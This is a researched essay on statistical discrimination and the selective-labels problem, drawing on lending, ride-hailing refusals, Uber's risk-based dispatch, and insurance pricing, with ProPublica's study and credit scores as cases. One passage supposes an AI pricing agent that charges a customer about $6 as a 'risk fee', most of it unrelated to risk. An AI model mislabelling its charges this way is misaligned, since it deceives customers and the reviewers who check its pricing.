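Stiglitz and Weiss use the word "redlined" for groups that cannot get a loan at any interest rate. They point out that such a group's projects may have a higher total return, to bank and borrower combined, than the projects banks do finance. This is the same gap as the one between 4.76% and 11.1%. They also describe a case where an interest cap helps by stopping banks from charging rates that push borrowers into riskier and less productive projects. A price cap can therefore cause refusals in one market and make another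 work better, depending on how customers respond to the price.

Their result also depends on the type of contract. Stiglitz (1995) acknowledges in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* that later work showed the rationing in the 1981 model disappears if entrepreneurs sell shares instead of borrowing, although other models find rationing in share markets too. A shop's agent that can't find a workable price may similarly be able to change the terms, for example by requiring the customer to read out a code at the door, which makes it harder to falsely claim non-delivery.

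### The outcomes an agent never sees

A new customer from the 6% area can in principle lower her score below the threshold by placing clean orders. If the area rate is weighted as 50 orders, 13 clean orders bring her score to 3/63, or 4.76%. But she can't build that record if the agent refuses her first order.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. A model learns from known outcomes, called "labels", and earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known. The people with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of everyone who applied.

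Repayment data can be missing for most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, a US online lender. In 2012, LendingClub received 390,644 applications and rejected 337,277 of them, about 86%. It issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660. About 16% of the loans it issued ended in default, but nobody can tell from these records how often the applicants below 660 would have repaid. A model can estimate that only by extending a pattern from other people.

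Lenders have tried to fill the gap by guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study in which Crook and Banasik found the necessary assumption valid only under narrow conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a different method, contraction, which relies on disagreement between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have held, so researchers can observe their outcomes. Researchers can then determine which of those defendants a model would have held and compare the results with the strict judge's.

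Contraction needs disagreement between decision-makers, but a single AI agent with a fixed cut-off refuses everyone above it, so their outcomes are never observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this problem among human experts. The usual statistical corrections require every kind of person to have some chance of acceptance, which is not the case where all the experts agree to refuse.

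An agent could make another part of the problem easier, because its operator can log everything it reads. A judge or courier may act on something that never enters the records, such as how a person looked or sounded, so the people they accept may be safer than the records suggest. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring this leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. In such cases, the method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers, and only for certain measures of error. Even with complete logs, an exact answer still requires accepting some customers of every kind.

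Without them, an early run of bad luck can become permanent. Suppose an area's true loss rate is 3%, well below the threshold, and the agent judges the area by its own first 50 orders. There is about a 19% chance that three or more of them end in a loss. The agent would then put the rate at 6% or higher, stop serving the area, and never see evidence that it was wrong. If it waited for 500 orders, the chance of such a mistake would be about 2%. Small areas and small groups take longer to produce 500 orders, so they are more exposed to this mistake.

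Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, prove a more general version for hiring. In their model, employers have no prejudice, the groups are equally skilled, and everyone can see the results of past hires. Employers must learn separately for each group how a worker's visible characteristics relate to skill. If an early error makes the minority look worse, employers hire from the majority and learn nothing more about the minority, a result the paper calls perpetual underestimation. Even a slight difference in the groups' sizes frequently produces it. Employers then lose as well as workers, because the total loss from bad hires keeps growing in proportion to the number of hires.

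Customers may also change their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a decision-maker whose published model affects how people behave, and who sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. The paper calls training on the accepted people alone the naive solution. Honest customers in a refused area may stop trying to order, while someone with a stolen card may try again from a new account. When the operator reopens the area, the first orders may make the neighbourhood look worse than it is.

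### Beliefs that refusals make true

In the examples so far, the agent's belief about an area was wrong, and refusals hid the evidence that would have shown this. Refusals can also make a belief correct, as Arrow argued about training. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, analyse employers who assign workers from two initially identical groups to a better or a worse job. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only a noisy test result and the worker's group. Employers use the same kind of threshold as the shop, giving a worker the better job if the odds that he is trained, multiplied by the gain from a trained worker, exceed the loss from an untrained one.

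One of their examples uses a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. In this version, with invented numbers, a quarter of trained workers pass, two-thirds of untrained workers fail, and everyone else gets an unclear result. If employers accept unclear results, training raises a worker's chance of the better job from 33% to 100%. If they reject unclear results, training raises it only from zero to 25%. With a suitable spread of training costs, this smaller gain lowers the share of workers who train from 60% to 22.5%.

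Both policies then look justified. When 60% of a group train, 77% of its unclear results come from trained workers, compared with only about 40% when 22.5% train. If a good assignment gains as much as a bad one loses, an employer should accept workers with unclear results from the first group and reject those from the second. Every employer's statistics are accurate, but the groups differ only because employers treated them differently. Coate and Loury show that the pessimistic outcome is worse for employers too, since it leaves them with fewer trained workers.

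Customers make comparable investments, such as buying a lockable parcel box or working to keep a clean borrowing record. If the agent refuses the whole street regardless, a box won't change its decision, so nobody buys one and the theft rate stays at 6%. The effect is probably weaker for parcels than for jobs, because customers have limited control over thieves and may want a box for other shops' deliveries. It should be stronger in lending, where the customer's own conduct matters more.

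In Coate and Loury's model, one small employer can't break the pattern. Workers choose their training before they know which employer they will meet, so a single generous employer doesn't change their incentives. An operator that handles most deliveries in a city could break it, because its policy largely determines whether a parcel box is worth buying. Several shops whose agents run on the same AI model could sustain a bad pattern across a whole city, and a change to that model could end it.

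Coate and Loury find that forcing employers to promote both groups at the same rate can remove the stereotype or make it worse. If employers remain pessimistic about one group and lower the bar for its workers, those workers may see little need to train. For the shop, this is a reason to reward customers who install a parcel box rather than to ignore theft altogether.

### Serving some doubtful customers in order to learn

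The simplest solution is for the shop to accept the new customer's orders until the first loss and then stop. If customers' true rates vary around 6% in the way the formula assumes, she has about a 49% chance of getting through 13 orders without a loss. The shop should expect to lose about $5.49 in total over those 13 orders. After that, the customers who remain are profitable on average. The shop would be ahead overall from the 47th order and would have gained about $6.70 per new customer by the 100th.

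So an operator that expects repeat business shouldn't refuse her, even if it cares only about its own profit. The one-order threshold is too strict because it leaves out the value of what the order would reveal. The established customer who also scored 6% after 200 orders would need 65 more clean orders to reach the threshold, so the operator has much less to gain from giving that customer another chance.

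The calculation fails if most customers place only a few orders, or if they take their clean record to a competitor. It also depends on how far ahead the operator plans, because a shop that needs to show a profit this quarter has less reason to explore than one planning for years. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, analyses a simplified setting without individual features and finds that the best policy differs sharply depending on whether the decision-maker discounts future rewards.

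An agent can learn about an area or a type of customer without serving everyone. Kilbertus and colleagues propose accepting every kind of applicant with at least some probability. The choice can be random, or the agent can accept every tenth doubtful order. In one version, the decision-maker accepts everyone who looks safe and randomises only among the rest. If the agent accepts one in ten of the doubtful orders, the operator counts each of their outcomes ten times when retraining the model, so that each accepted order also represents the nine that the agent refused. Very low acceptance rates save money but make the results noisy, because a single unusual order stands for many others.

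Their lending simulation shows why an overly strict initial cut-off is hard to correct. A new bank lends only to people above some credit score, trains a model on their repayments, and then uses the model to decide who gets a loan. When the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, and collecting more data of the same kind didn't help. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker that starts out too strict and always uses a fixed cut-off will never reach the best policy. Lowering the cut-off helps, but the bank still doesn't learn whether people below the new one would repay.

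Kilbertus and colleagues also simulated parole decisions using records of Broward County defendants whom COMPAS had scored. The fixed cut-off did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the policies with some random acceptance had produced more total benefit, even counting their early mistakes, and they released white and non-white defendants at more similar rates. The researchers treated rearrests in the records as the truth, though they acknowledged that the records probably had selective labels too. The experiment shows that random acceptance can make up for its early mistakes, but not how soon it would do so in a shop.

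Serving 500 orders from the 6% area would cost the shop about $520 if the estimate is right. If the true rate is 3%, the same orders would earn about $740, and the shop would have learned that the area is worth serving. It could reduce the cost by starting with low-value orders, although thieves and fraudsters may behave differently when there is less to steal.

If no single firm would recover the cost, someone else may have to pay it. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidizing employers to hire from the group they know too little about, and ending the subsidy once there are enough data. In their model, the total subsidy hardly grows as the market gets larger. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, created statistical discrimination among participants in an experiment and found that hiring subsidies practically eliminated it. Komiyama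 and Noda warn, based on the same line of experiments, that the gains don't last if the subsidy ends before employers have changed their beliefs.

If the agent accepts one doubtful customer in ten at random, it risks losing money, and it also refuses nine others who look exactly the same. Some of them will reasonably object to losing a lottery they didn't know about. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unacceptable to release defendants by coin flip, and they leave open how to explore ethically in different fields. For a $20 basket, random acceptance is easier to defend than a blanket refusal, since some customers get served and the rest may benefit later. It is much harder to defend when the risk is an assault, because the operator would gain the information while the courier took the danger. The operator would need the courier's informed agreement first.

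## Refused rides: evidence from ride-hailing

A ride-hailing driver makes much the same decision as the delivery agent, but has only a few seconds and knows little more than the pickup point, the rider's star rating and perhaps a name. Apps such as Uber and Lyft offer each request to a nearby driver, who can accept it, ignore it, or accept it and cancel later. Researchers can therefore send similar requests from riders who differ in apparent race and count the refusals.

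### Seattle and Boston

*Racial and Gender Discrimination in Transportation Network Companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2016) reports on nearly 1,500 rides in two cities. In Seattle, Black and white research assistants took 581 trips on set routes using UberX (Uber's standard service), Lyft, and Flywheel, an app for hailing ordinary taxis. Before each request, the apps quoted Black and white riders similar waits, but Uber and Lyft drivers took longer to accept requests from Black riders. On UberX, Black riders also waited about 30% longer for the car to arrive. Arrival times did not differ significantly on Lyft or Flywheel.

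The Seattle results had other possible explanations. Some assistants might have logged their times more slowly than others, and an Uber driver who wasn't expecting a Black passenger might have taken longer to spot the rider. The researchers also suspected that some Uber drivers were accepting requests and then cancelling, but they hadn't given the assistants clear instructions to record cancellations.

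In Boston, eight students each requested rides under two profiles, one with a first name that people strongly associate with African Americans and one with a name they associate with white people. Drivers cancelled 66 of the 911 requests the students sent between November 2015 and March 2016, including nine cases in which the driver never formally cancelled but made no attempt at a pickup or started the trip without the student. UberX drivers cancelled 10.1% of requests under Black-sounding names and 4.9% under white-sounding ones. The name had no such effect on Lyft.

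Men in sparsely populated areas experienced most of the extra cancellations. A Black-sounding name raised a man's cancellation rate in these areas by 15.7 percentage points, more than tripling it. The names made no difference elsewhere.

The students also ran into automated risk checks. Banks, Uber and Lyft flagged the research team's payment cards because so many rides appeared on so few of them, and Uber cancelled accounts under the students' pseudonyms. These checks ended the experiment early. Although the students used false names, they paid for every ride, so the fraud suspicions were false positives.

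The difference between Uber and Lyft probably comes from what each app showed its drivers. Uber drivers saw a location and a star rating before accepting, but saw the name only after. A driver who wanted to avoid Black riders therefore had to cancel, which the students could count. Lyft drivers saw the name and photo with the request, so they could ignore the request and the app would offer it to another driver. Equal cancellation rates on Lyft therefore don't show that its drivers treated riders equally, and the slower acceptances in Seattle suggest that some did not.

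The later journal article, *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies* (Ge, Knittel and colleagues, 2020), covers nearly 1,000 Boston rides and finds that the extra cancellations on Uber did not lead to measurably longer waits. The study may have been too small to detect the delay. There were about five extra cancellations per 100 requests. If each one delays the rider by five minutes, the average wait rises by only 16 seconds, or about 6% of the average Uber wait in Seattle. The researchers estimate that detecting a 5% difference would take roughly 1,700 rides. The working paper also excluded 46 rides with an earlier cancellation from its analysis of waits, and those are the rides where a delay would show up.

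### Taxis and apps in Los Angeles

Any judgment of the apps depends on how they compare with taxis. The Seattle assistants also hailed 36 taxis from the kerb. The first empty taxi stopped nearly 60% of the time for white assistants and less than 20% for Black assistants.

*Ridehail Revolution* (Brown, 2018) made a fuller comparison of Uber, Lyft and taxis ordered by phone in Los Angeles. Over nine weeks in late 2017, 18 students requested 1,704 rides between two sites about two miles apart. They dressed plainly, used their own names and had ratings of at least 4.5 stars. Brown counted a taxi request as cancelled if the dispatcher didn't answer or had no cars, if the driver refused service, or if no taxi came within an hour.

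| | Taxi | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled, Black riders | 26% | 6% | 7% |
| Cancelled, white riders | 14% | 2% | 3% |
| Extra wait for Black riders (95% range) | 6 min 14 s to 14 min 47 s | 11 s to 1 min 30 s | 32 s to 1 min 43 s |

After adjusting for time of day and taxi company, Brown found that taxis were 73% more likely to cancel on Black riders than on white riders, a gap of 11 percentage points. The adjusted gap was about four points on both Uber and Lyft, though the Lyft gap could have been due to chance.

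In relative terms, the apps did no better than the taxis, since 6% is three times 2%. But an app cancellation did the rider much less harm. The app assigned another driver 18 seconds later on average, and all but four of the 1,270 app requests ended in a ride, while nearly a fifth of the taxi requests did not. A biased driver does limited harm when the next driver can decide differently, but a rider has no such second chance when a single agent decides every request.

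Brown suggests that cashless payment, ratings and greater accountability help explain why the apps discriminated less. Twice, a taxi driver demanded cash up front, both times from a Black man. One driver feared that the rider wouldn't pay, and the other said passengers had scammed him at that stop before. Uber and Lyft remove this risk by charging a stored card. But two incidents are too few to show how much of the difference comes from payment, and the apps differ from taxis in many other ways.

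The taxi drivers also began to recognise the students' route, and some waited nearby for the next call. Brown therefore treats her taxi figures as low estimates. Her students rode only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., so the study doesn't cover rides late at night, when fear of crime might matter more.

### Hiding the rider's race

Some platforms responded to the early studies by removing the rider's name and photo from the request. Mejia and Parker (*When transparency fails*, 2021) tested whether this worked on one major platform in Washington, DC, in autumn 2018. They varied the names and photos on rider profiles, and added a rainbow filter to some photos to signal support for LGBT rights.

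Bias had disappeared at the request stage, but it returned once drivers had accepted a ride and could see who the rider was. In *New Research Finds Racial Bias in Rideshare Platforms* (2020), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Mejia puts the cancellation rates at about 3% for white riders and 8% for under-represented minorities. Drivers also cancelled more often on riders whose profiles had a rainbow filter, but they treated men and women alike. At peak times, when fares are higher, drivers cancelled less often on non-white riders, but the filter's effect did not shrink in the same way.

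Their *Online Appendix for “When Transparency Fails”* gives detailed counts for an earlier run in 2017. A computer program picked a profile at random and requested a ride from a central Metro station to an airport. If the driver hadn't cancelled within three minutes, the researchers cancelled and the driver received a fee. Every profile waited about 25 seconds for a match and got a quoted wait of about six minutes. The cancellations differed:

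| | Black profiles | White profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak | 32 of 388 (8.2%) | 13 of 395 (3.3%) |
| Peak | 18 of 391 (4.6%) | 12 of 393 (3.1%) |

The appendix reports both gaps as highly significant. On these counts, the off-peak gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap as large as the peak one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. For the 2018 experiment, Mejia and Parker switched to methods better suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

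Hiding a rider's name until a driver accepts can leave the rider worse off than showing it from the start. The rider loses a few seconds if a driver ignores the request, but loses all the time spent waiting if a driver accepts and then cancels. In LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Mejia and Parker recommend that platforms either show riders' characteristics from the start or hide them until the last moment at which driver and rider can still meet safely. Ge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, which they call counterintuitive, about Lyft's design.

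Hiding names completely also has a drawback. Ge and colleagues suggest that rider and driver could confirm each other's identity with a passcode, but they warn that a driver who has to carry someone he would have refused may give that person a low rating. The driver's bias would then affect the rider's record instead of causing a refusal. An automated system that treats ratings as evidence about the individual would give that record more weight than a neighbourhood average, even though the rating might reflect the driver's bias more than the rider's behaviour.

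Penalties for cancelling can also lead drivers to hide their refusals. KQED (2016), a public broadcaster in San Francisco, described Uber drivers who avoided the penalty by idling or driving the other way until the rider cancelled. The rider sometimes paid a fee for cancelling. Don MacKenzie, a researcher on the Seattle and Boston study, told KQED that drivers have plenty of valid reasons to cancel, so it is virtually impossible to prove bias in a single case. A platform can still look for a pattern of bias across a driver's rides, and Mejia and Parker propose sending fewer requests to drivers whose cancellations show one.

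An operator can easily leave the customer's name out of the data an AI agent sees when it accepts an order, and give the name only to the courier. But if the courier can still cancel, the Washington result suggests that some of the bias will return through cancellations.

### Fear, dislike or earnings

Ge and colleagues planned their Boston routes on the theory that drivers respond to "a mixture of fear and greed", meaning the risk of harm from the passenger or someone at the pickup point, and the money they expect to make. The same students requested rides on the same routes under both names, so a dangerous or unprofitable location can't by itself explain why the name mattered. Drivers may have inferred from the name that the rider was more likely to rob them, tip badly or complain, or they may just have disliked Black passengers.

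The results fit more than one of these motives. A driver might avoid an isolated pickup because he is afraid with nobody else around, or because it could leave him far from his next fare. A driver who dislikes Black riders may also be quicker to act on that dislike when the job is already unattractive. UberX drivers in Boston were more likely to cancel near subway stations, too. The researchers suggest that drivers may have expected poorer passengers there, or less revenue because the car ride was only one leg of a longer journey.

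The peak-time result is just as ambiguous. In the break-even rule p < m / (m + L), higher pay raises m, so a driver worried about losses should tolerate more risk. But higher pay also means that a driver gives up more money by refusing a rider they dislike. Drivers may also have cancelled less at peak times partly because fewer of those rides were in the dark, since the off-peak hours in the 2017 run included the whole period from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m.

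Drivers' own accounts mix the motives for refusing rides. *The Roots of Bias on Uber* (2018), a study of drivers' forum posts, quotes a driver whose rating dipped after a bad experience with passengers from a Black entertainment awards show. The driver then resolved to cancel whenever a group of Black men appeared. In the post, the driver starts from a worry about ratings and generalises from a single night to an entire race, without mentioning robbery.

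Wait times by neighbourhood are even weaker evidence. *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions?* (2022) cites research that found longer waits in Chicago's communities of colour but no significant link between Uber's estimated waits and race or income in Atlanta. The longer waits in Chicago may not be due to drivers avoiding anyone. Carnegie Mellon University describes a simulation of the city, led by Anna Cobb, in which Black riders waited notably longer even when every driver treated riders equally. Many Black residents live on the South Side, far from the busy downtown area where drivers gather.

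Several kinds of evidence could separate the motives:

- **Better information about the rider.** If drivers fear crime, the racial gap should shrink when some profiles carry a verified identity or a long record of safe trips. The Washington profiles in 2017 all had 4.8 stars and the gap remained, but a star average says little about whether someone is dangerous.
- **Guaranteed earnings.** If drivers expect smaller tips or shorter trips from Black riders, a fixed payment for the ride should close the gap.
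- **Experience.** Drivers who lack information should discriminate less as they learn. *Spatial, Social and Data Gaps in On-Demand Mobility Services* (2023) cites research on taxis in which differences in service between neighbourhoods fell as drivers gained experience. That supports the information theory for places, though not necessarily for passengers.
- **What happened on the next ride.** A rider whom one driver drops usually gets another, so the platform can see how the trip went. If dropped Black riders cause no more trouble than other riders on similar trips, the first drivers' fears were unfounded.

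The last test avoids much of the selective-labels problem, which is that a shop never learns how the customers it refuses would have behaved. The test needs the platform's own records, and studying serious violence would need an enormous number of rides. The experiments in Boston, Los Angeles and Washington didn't measure whether Black riders posed any greater risk. They show that drivers refused riders unequally and that the refused testers meant no harm, but they can't show how much of the gap came from fear.

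### Matching instead of refusing

Uber has software that estimates risk without leaving the decision to the driver. Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD, adjusts which driver gets which rider, according to *Uber's record on safety is clear* (Nilles, 2025). Hannah Nilles, Uber's head of safety for the Americas, wrote it as a public response to criticism that the company had done too little about sexual assault. In her example, when a new rider requests a late-night trip in an area known for nightlife, the system may give priority to experienced drivers with a strong record of late-night trips and good feedback from riders.

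S-RAD tries to lower the risk by assigning a different driver, so the rider still gets a car. This adds an option to the delivery agent's five responses. S-RAD is meant to protect riders and drivers from each other, so it isn't purely self-protection.

Nilles says S-RAD has cut the rate of reported sexual assault and misconduct by 10% since its launch, as part of a 44% fall in reports of serious sexual assault between 2017 and 2022. She doesn't explain how Uber separated S-RAD's effect from that of its other safety measures. Reports could also have fallen by a different amount than incidents, as can happen with police data on theft.

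Nilles makes a stronger case against blocking risky trips. She argues that refusing every late-night request from a bar would strand people or encourage them to drive drunk. By Uber's count, the most serious reports arise on about one trip in 5 million. Suppose a model could find the 1% of trips that account for 20% of those incidents, which would be impressive. Each flagged trip would be 20 times as risky as average, but the risk would still be only one in 250,000. Uber would have to refuse 250,000 rides to prevent one such incident, and some of the stranded riders would face other dangers. Sending a different driver would do far less harm, although riders might wait longer, and Nilles gives no figures on that.

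Matching can still pass on prejudice. The Intercept's *Uber Patents Reveal Experiments With Predictive Algorithms to Identify Risky Drivers* examines Uber patents for scoring drivers. These patents are separate from S-RAD, and Uber said they were not tied to any current product. One describes a safety score based partly on riders' reports, which experts told The Intercept could reproduce riders' biases. The patent also treats drivers who work at night as less safe. Jeremy Gillula, a privacy engineer, objected that race may correlate with working hours, for instance among people who drive as a second job.

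The same concern applies to S-RAD because, according to Nilles, it can use rider feedback to choose drivers. Bhairavi Desai, who leads the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told The Intercept that some drivers believed riders had rated them lower for being Muslim. If that happens often, S-RAD could steer late-night work away from Muslim drivers without using religion as an input. Rider scores based on drivers' complaints would have the same problem. An operator could check for it by comparing the complaints with evidence that doesn't depend on opinion, such as a recording or a confirmed failure to pay.

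### When there is no driver

A robotaxi has no driver who might refuse a ride because of the passenger's name or a fear of the street. The operator decides which areas to serve and where empty cars wait. Driver safety, Amazon's stated reason for excluding two Washington ZIP codes, no longer applies, but the operator may still worry about vandalism, passengers' safety or the cost of sending cars to places with few customers.

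Removing the driver's prejudice would not by itself equalise service. Carnegie Mellon University describes a Chicago simulation in which Black riders had longer waits, and a robotaxi fleet stationed downtown would reproduce them.

An outsider could test whether a service boundary amounts to redlining by comparing neighbourhoods just inside it with those just outside. If the two sides have comparable demand, roads and distance from the depot, but the excluded side consistently has more Black residents, the operator should have to explain the boundary. A boundary is easier to check than a driver's cancellations because it applies to everyone at an address. Waits inside the boundary are harder to judge from a map, since an operator can include a neighbourhood and still keep almost no cars nearby.

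## Higher prices: evidence from insurance and ride fares

Ride-hailing drivers can turn a rider away but can't charge that rider more. Insurers can do both, and they usually respond to risk by charging more. Like an AI agent, an insurer's pricing software applies a single policy to every customer.

### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer starts with expected claims, which is the number of claims per customer multiplied by their average cost. Suppose that 4 in every 100 insured cars produce a claim each year, and that the average claim costs $5,000. Expected claims are then $200 per car. The insurer adds fixed expenses, say $50 for issuing and servicing the policy. It also has to cover expenses that grow with the premium, such as commissions and taxes, and a profit margin. If these take 20% and 5% of the premium, the base premium is:

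(expected claims + fixed expenses) / (1 − variable expenses − margin) = (200 + 50) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = $333

The insurer then multiplies this base by rating factors, which adjust it for the individual. A driver might get 1.2 for her territory (the area where she keeps the car), 1.5 for a poor credit history, and 0.9 for careful driving recorded by a phone app. She would pay $540, compared with $360 if she had good credit and a credit factor of 1.

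Multiplying the whole premium by a risk factor can overcharge people even when the factor is right. A territory factor of 1.2 implies $40 more in expected claims, which justifies about $53 more in premium. But multiplying this whole premium by 1.2 adds $67, because it also raises the charge for fixed expenses such as billing, which costs the same in every neighbourhood. An auditor can find this error because each part of the price is a number in the insurer's formula.

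### Cost and willingness to pay

Some price differences have nothing to do with risk. Insurers call it price optimisation when they vary premiums by how customers are likely to react, for example by charging more to those who probably won't shop around. In WTAW's *Texas Department of Insurance Reminds Insurers That Texas Prohibits Discriminatory Rates*, the Texas regulator calls the practice illegal because two policyholders with the same risk can get different increases. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, argues in *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* that the practice penalises loyal customers and people without the time or choices to shop effectively.

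Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) compares price optimization in insurance with the case of Instacart, a grocery delivery company, which dropped an AI tool that let shops charge customers different prices for the same products. One investigation had found differences of up to 23%.

A customer can't easily tell the two kinds of price difference apart. In the earlier delivery example, the shop needed a surcharge of $1.11 to break even on the new customer from the 6% area, but she would have paid up to $6 extra before going elsewhere. An agent told to maximise profit could charge her close to $6 and call it a risk fee, although about $4.89 of it would be unrelated to risk. If the operator makes the agent record the expected loss before it sets a price, anyone reviewing the order can separate the charge for risk from the extra profit.

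### The ProPublica study

In 2017, ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, published with Consumer Reports, compared premiums with insurers' payouts in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas, the only states that released payouts by ZIP code. It examined liability insurance, which pays for injuries and damage the driver causes to others.

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains the method. The reporters used quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. For each ZIP code, they calculated the average liability payout per insured car. They fitted one curve relating premiums to this average in minority ZIP codes and another for the remaining ZIP codes, and compared the two curves at similar average payouts.

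In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in minority areas than in comparably risky white ones. So did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, though in those three states the gap appeared only in the riskiest areas. Some insurers, including subsidiaries of Allstate, Geico and Liberty Mutual, charged an average of 30% more in minority areas.

The article opens with two Geico customers in Chicago. Otis Nash lived in East Garfield Park, a mostly minority area where insurers paid out $172 per car each year. Ryan Hedges lived in mostly white Lake View, where insurers paid out $216. Payouts were 20% lower in Nash's area, yet he paid 51% more than Hedges for liability cover ($831 against $550).

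The 51% gap reflects both the neighbourhood and differences between the men. Nash was 26 and Hedges 34, and younger drivers often pay more. ProPublica's quotes for the same imaginary driver in both areas give a fairer comparison. Geico quoted $409 in Nash's area and $338 in Hedges's, which is still 21% more in Nash's area, although the payouts would suggest a lower price there.

### What survives the objections

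Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017) reports an objection from James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group. He said the study relied on one driver and ignored the many other factors that affect a premium. But ProPublica held the driver constant to isolate the effect of the address, and it got similar results with all 44 of the driver profiles it had.

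Lynch also said that insurers never ask about race or income. That rules out using either one directly, but an address can still act as a proxy. In 1940, the insurer Travelers refused to cover Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice. It told him this was because Harlem was a "congested area", not because he was Black. Congestion can cause accidents, so the explanation is hard to judge without the insurer's figures.

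The California Department of Insurance objected more convincingly that one company's losses in a ZIP code may differ a good deal from the industry average. ProPublica replied that such differences were unlikely to produce a consistent pattern of higher prices in minority areas. The Illinois regulator called the method incomplete and oversimplified.

Average payouts don't measure one driver's risk, which weakens that reply. Suppose payouts average $200 per car in two areas. Every driver in the first area costs the insurer $200, while half the drivers in the second cost $100 and half cost $300. The safer drivers in the second area are better customers than anyone in the first.

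Differences in coverage could also skew the results. A policy with a low limit pays less after a serious crash, and outside California the payout figures mixed policies with different limits. If drivers in poorer areas buy less coverage, as seems likely, payouts there understate the cost to insurers of the generous policy that ProPublica priced. Hedges, for example, had higher injury limits than Nash. California's figures used a single level of coverage, and a smaller share of insurers showed a gap there, though the state's stricter price regulation could also explain that.

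For one Allstate company in Illinois, average payouts explained only 13% of the variation in premiums across minority ZIP codes and 23% across other ZIP codes. ProPublica took such results as a sign that premiums have little to do with risk, but they could equally mean that average payouts are a poor measure of the risk Allstate was pricing.

The best check, which the reporters could make in only one case, used the losses by ZIP code that Nationwide had disclosed in a California filing. Their correlation with the state's figures was only 0.43, which supports the regulator's objection. But when ProPublica replaced the state's figures with Nationwide's, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary grew from 14% to 21%. The study doesn't prove that Nash's premium was too high for his own risk, but it gives regulators good reason to demand the same figures from other insurers.

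Part of California's gap may come from how insurers handle sparse data. When a ZIP code has too few claims for a reliable estimate, the state lets insurers group it with neighbouring ZIP codes of their choice. The companies with the largest gaps said in their filings that they did this. The sparsely populated areas tend to be whiter, and the grouping often made their risk look lower than it did in the state's own data. An agent that replaces missing data with averages from nearby areas could produce the same pattern, since the result depends on which areas it picks.

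### Credit scores

Many US home insurers also use credit history to set prices. Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing Protection*, found that homeowners with low credit scores pay 24% more than those with high scores for identical coverage. When Washington State banned the use of credit information, the link between credit scores and prices weakened considerably.

Consumer Federation of America's *Penalized* (2025) puts the penalty much higher, at $1,996 a year, or 99%. A letter to Allstate from Elizabeth Warren and 19 other members of Congress (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) converts the 24% to $550 a year. Both estimates imply a premium of roughly $2,000 to $2,300 for someone with good credit, so the gap between them comes mainly from the size of the penalty. The federation's brief builds on research that uses standardised quotes. Customers can reject an expensive quote, so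 its figure may overstate what people actually pay.

Insurers defend the scores by saying that people with poor credit file more claims. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, answers that nobody independent has reviewed the data, and that the penalty for poor credit ranges from a few percent in some states to 181% in Pennsylvania. States have different rules and hazards, so the variation alone doesn't refute the insurers, but a range that wide needs an explanation.

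The lawmakers argue that an insurer can cancel the policy of someone who stops paying, so it doesn't need to predict repayment as a lender does. That is true, but it doesn't address the argument that credit predicts damage or claims. They also asked Allstate whether, in states that ban credit scoring, customers who would have had low scores cost more to insure than others. If they don't, the main defence of the surcharge fails.

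Even an accurate credit score may be a poor basis for setting prices if the aim is to reduce losses. In the preprint *Price signals and credit penalties in the home insurance market*, Nick Graetz points out that nobody can lower their risk of hurricane damage by improving their credit. Using quotes in which only the credit score and ZIP code varied, Graetz found that disaster risk explained just 28% of the variation in premiums. Premiums are therefore an unclear guide for homeowners deciding where to live or whether to strengthen a roof.

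Insurers also buy information about past claims. Rouzer (2026) writes in *The Shadowy Databases Used to Deny Access to Affordable Insurance*, for the National Consumer Law Center, that the databases holding this information cover nearly every US insurance customer and sometimes record people who only asked about filing a claim. Insurers spent about $3 billion on claims information and other data in 2025. If delivery agents shared a similar database, a customer who asked one shop about a missing parcel might pay more at another.

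### Driving data and non-renewal

Claims are rare, so a few years without one are weak evidence of how safely someone drives, just as a few orders without problems are weak evidence about a shop's customer. Telematics, which records how someone drives, can provide evidence from every trip.

But driving data can contain proxies too. If an insurer charges more for driving at night, people who work night shifts will pay more however carefully they drive. The insurer should check whether night driving still predicts claims after accounting for speed, braking and distance. The Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine suggests that other states may follow Colorado in giving telematics specific attention.

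An insurer can also refuse a longtime customer by declining to renew a policy. An AI model could make that decision from a satellite photo of a roof, for example, but outsiders have little idea how often models drive such decisions. The lawmakers even had to ask Allstate how often it denies coverage because of credit information. The Texas Department of Insurance reminds insurers in *Commissioner’s Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with the same laws on unfair discrimination as any others.

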